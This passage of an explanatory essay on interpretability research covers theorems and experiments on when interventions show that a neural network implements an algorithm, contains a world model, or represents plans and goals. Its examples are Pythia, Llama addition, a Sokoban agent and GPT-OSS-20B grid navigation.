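1. One could list the possible inputs one after another, as with all finite texts.
2. Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activity leads to each possible answer.
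4. The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof works because the map can perform the algorithm's computation. Since the activity identifies the input, a complicated enough map can look up the value of any variable in the algorithm and store it separately. When a researcher changes that value, the reverse map can look up activity that makes the rest of the network produce the answer the algorithm would now give. The third assumption guarantees that such activity exists.

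Geiger and colleagues compare this theorem with arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, even a rock or a wall carries out any computation. Some philosophers hoped to avoid this conclusion by requiring a system to respond to changes as the algorithm would. The theorem shows that we must also restrict the map.

In practice, maps can match an algorithm to networks that don't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences in which two people find something and one gives it to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the model should name Juana as the recipient. The algorithm checks whether the giver was the first or second person mentioned, then names the other one. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, but a flexible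 map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on randomly initialized, untrained models of every size. On a small untrained network for the task with two pairs, the most flexible map scored over 80%.

These maps worked on sentences outside their training data but failed when the test sentences used new names. The theorem guarantees only that a map exists for a given set of inputs, not that researchers can find it or that it will work on other inputs. For an algorithm that first copies one of the four objects, even the flexible maps scored only about 50%, probably because they were not flexible enough.

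### What a restriction on the map achieves

A rotation can't hold a lookup table for every sentence, so a match found with a rotation depends more on the network. As the largest Pythia model learned to name the recipient, the accuracy of rotations rose roughly along with the model's own, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn it into a formal argument for rotations. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even rotations can partly learn the task. They can also miss real structure, since some networks seem to store information in more complicated ways, such as arranging the days of the week in a circle.

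Geiger and colleagues justify restrictions by what those restrictions help us predict. They accept that even a contrived match gives researchers some control over a network, and are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm. But they don't think every such match is a good explanation. If a child really compares the two pairs, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, they should also succeed with arrows. A good match should support the same kind of prediction about a network. The flexible maps failed such a test when the names changed.

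Even simple maps can produce a false match. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a unit to a language model that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but affects nothing else. Suppose this unit is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and another unit is negative for singular verbs and positive for plural ones. "The man" gives (−3, −1) and "the woman" gives (3, −1). A 45-degree rotation lets researchers swap the sum of the two units without changing their difference. Putting the woman's sum, 2, into the man's sentence gives (0, 2), which makes the verb plural. The swap makes gender appear to control the verb, although it has no such effect in the unmodified model.

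Sutter and colleagues found a similar case in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. Using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, they found two dimensions of activity that seemed to record whether to carry a one. Swapping the value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and such swaps often worked. But when they removed both dimensions, the model still added with 98.8% accuracy. Other parts of a network can sometimes compensate for a missing one, so this doesn't prove that the model never used those dimensions, but it is good evidence that a successful swap can't by itself identify how a network normally works.

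### A theorem that requires competence

We can learn more from theorems about behavior when their premises exclude most systems. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider agents that pursue whatever goal someone gives them. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between sequences, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, which excludes systems such as thermostats. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

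The theorem also assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent can see the whole state and get from any state to any other. Under these assumptions, we can work out how the environment behaves just by giving the agent goals and watching what it does.

Suppose pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time. We ask the agent to press it 100 times and get either at most k openings or more than k, and to show by its first move which of these it is aiming for. A perfect agent aims for more than k when k is 69 or less, and for at most k when k is 70 or more. We can therefore infer that the door opens about 70% of the time. In general, the error in estimating a probability P is at most

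√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a probability of 50% and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points when n is 101 and 2.4 points when n is 1,001.

Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need such a model. An agent that wants the door open at the next step may need to know which of two buttons is more likely to work, but its choice doesn't show how likely either one is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that we can learn nothing about the size of any single probability from even perfect performance on such goals.

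They also tested a simplified version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents violated the theorem's assumption because they failed completely at some goals. The procedure still recovered the environment with a small average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences of subgoals.

The theorem shows that an agent's policy contains the information needed to simulate its environment. Richens and colleagues caution that it doesn't show how the agent uses that information, or whether the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table listing a good move for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem's conditions, though no part of it makes predictions. The theorem also doesn't reveal what an agent wants, because the researchers supply the goals. Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, the procedure starts from the goals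 and recovers the environment.

### What would show that a system has a goal

Suppose researchers claim that an agent in a maze wants cheese and that a certain pattern of activity represents this goal. They should fix a simple rule for reading the pattern before they test whether the pattern controls behavior, so that they can't adjust the rule to pass the test. They should then change the pattern to represent wanting water and check that the agent goes to the water and gets around walls as skillfully as before. This should also work in mazes that weren't used to find the pattern. Removing the pattern should make the agent stop seeking cheese.

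Researchers looking for an agent's goal can easily test a belief by mistake. If they change where a cheese-seeking agent thinks the cheese is, it will walk somewhere else even though its goal is still to reach the cheese.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, came close to meeting this standard for plans. They studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. They decided in advance to look for two things about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer for each. They trained linear classifiers to read these from the agent's internal activity. Unlike the maps that learn from swaps, the classifiers learned only to predict what the agent would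 do, so changing the activity was a separate test.

For that test, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and a pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route, compared with how often it did so when they added random patterns of similar strength.

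| Change to the agent's activity | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, learned patterns | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, learned patterns | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The agent's route usually changed as predicted, but attempts to change a box's route failed almost half the time in the first layer. Random patterns also produced the long route surprisingly often, so the success rates have to be judged against them. The classifiers also detected sensible plans in unusual puzzles, including some with extra boxes or walls that appeared partway through, though these are examples rather than measured success rates. This is strong evidence that the agent makes plans and acts on them, but it isn't evidence about its final goal, because both routes take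 the boxes to the same targets.

Results for a language model are weaker. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square in grids drawn as text. A small neural network could identify the contents of about 70% of squares from the model's internal activity. On one grid size, it scored 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear classifier. The small network usually placed the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions.

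Arghal and colleagues decoded a grid from the model's activity, and on average 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on that grid. This suggests the model acts on what it represents, but even more of its moves were optimal on the real grid. Of the moves that were not optimal on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one. Some of these may have been optimal there by chance, since two of the four moves are often optimal on a fairly open grid.

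The interventions mostly failed. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Doing this in a single layer, at the positions from which they had decoded the grid, did not work. Replacing activity in all layers at once changed the model's moves, but only when done at the positions of the grid's text or just before the model gave its move. Replacing all the activity at the grid's text is close to showing the model a different grid. The decoded map may therefore describe information that is present in the model but does not guide its moves.

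The model's behavior did not perfectly fit the simple goal of reaching the square either. When a grid contained a key but no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

Neither experiment changed what the agent was trying to achieve. To show such a change in the Sokoban agent, researchers would have to find activity that makes it bring boxes to targets, alter that activity so that the agent brings them to the corners instead, and check that it plans good routes to the corners in puzzles it has never seen.
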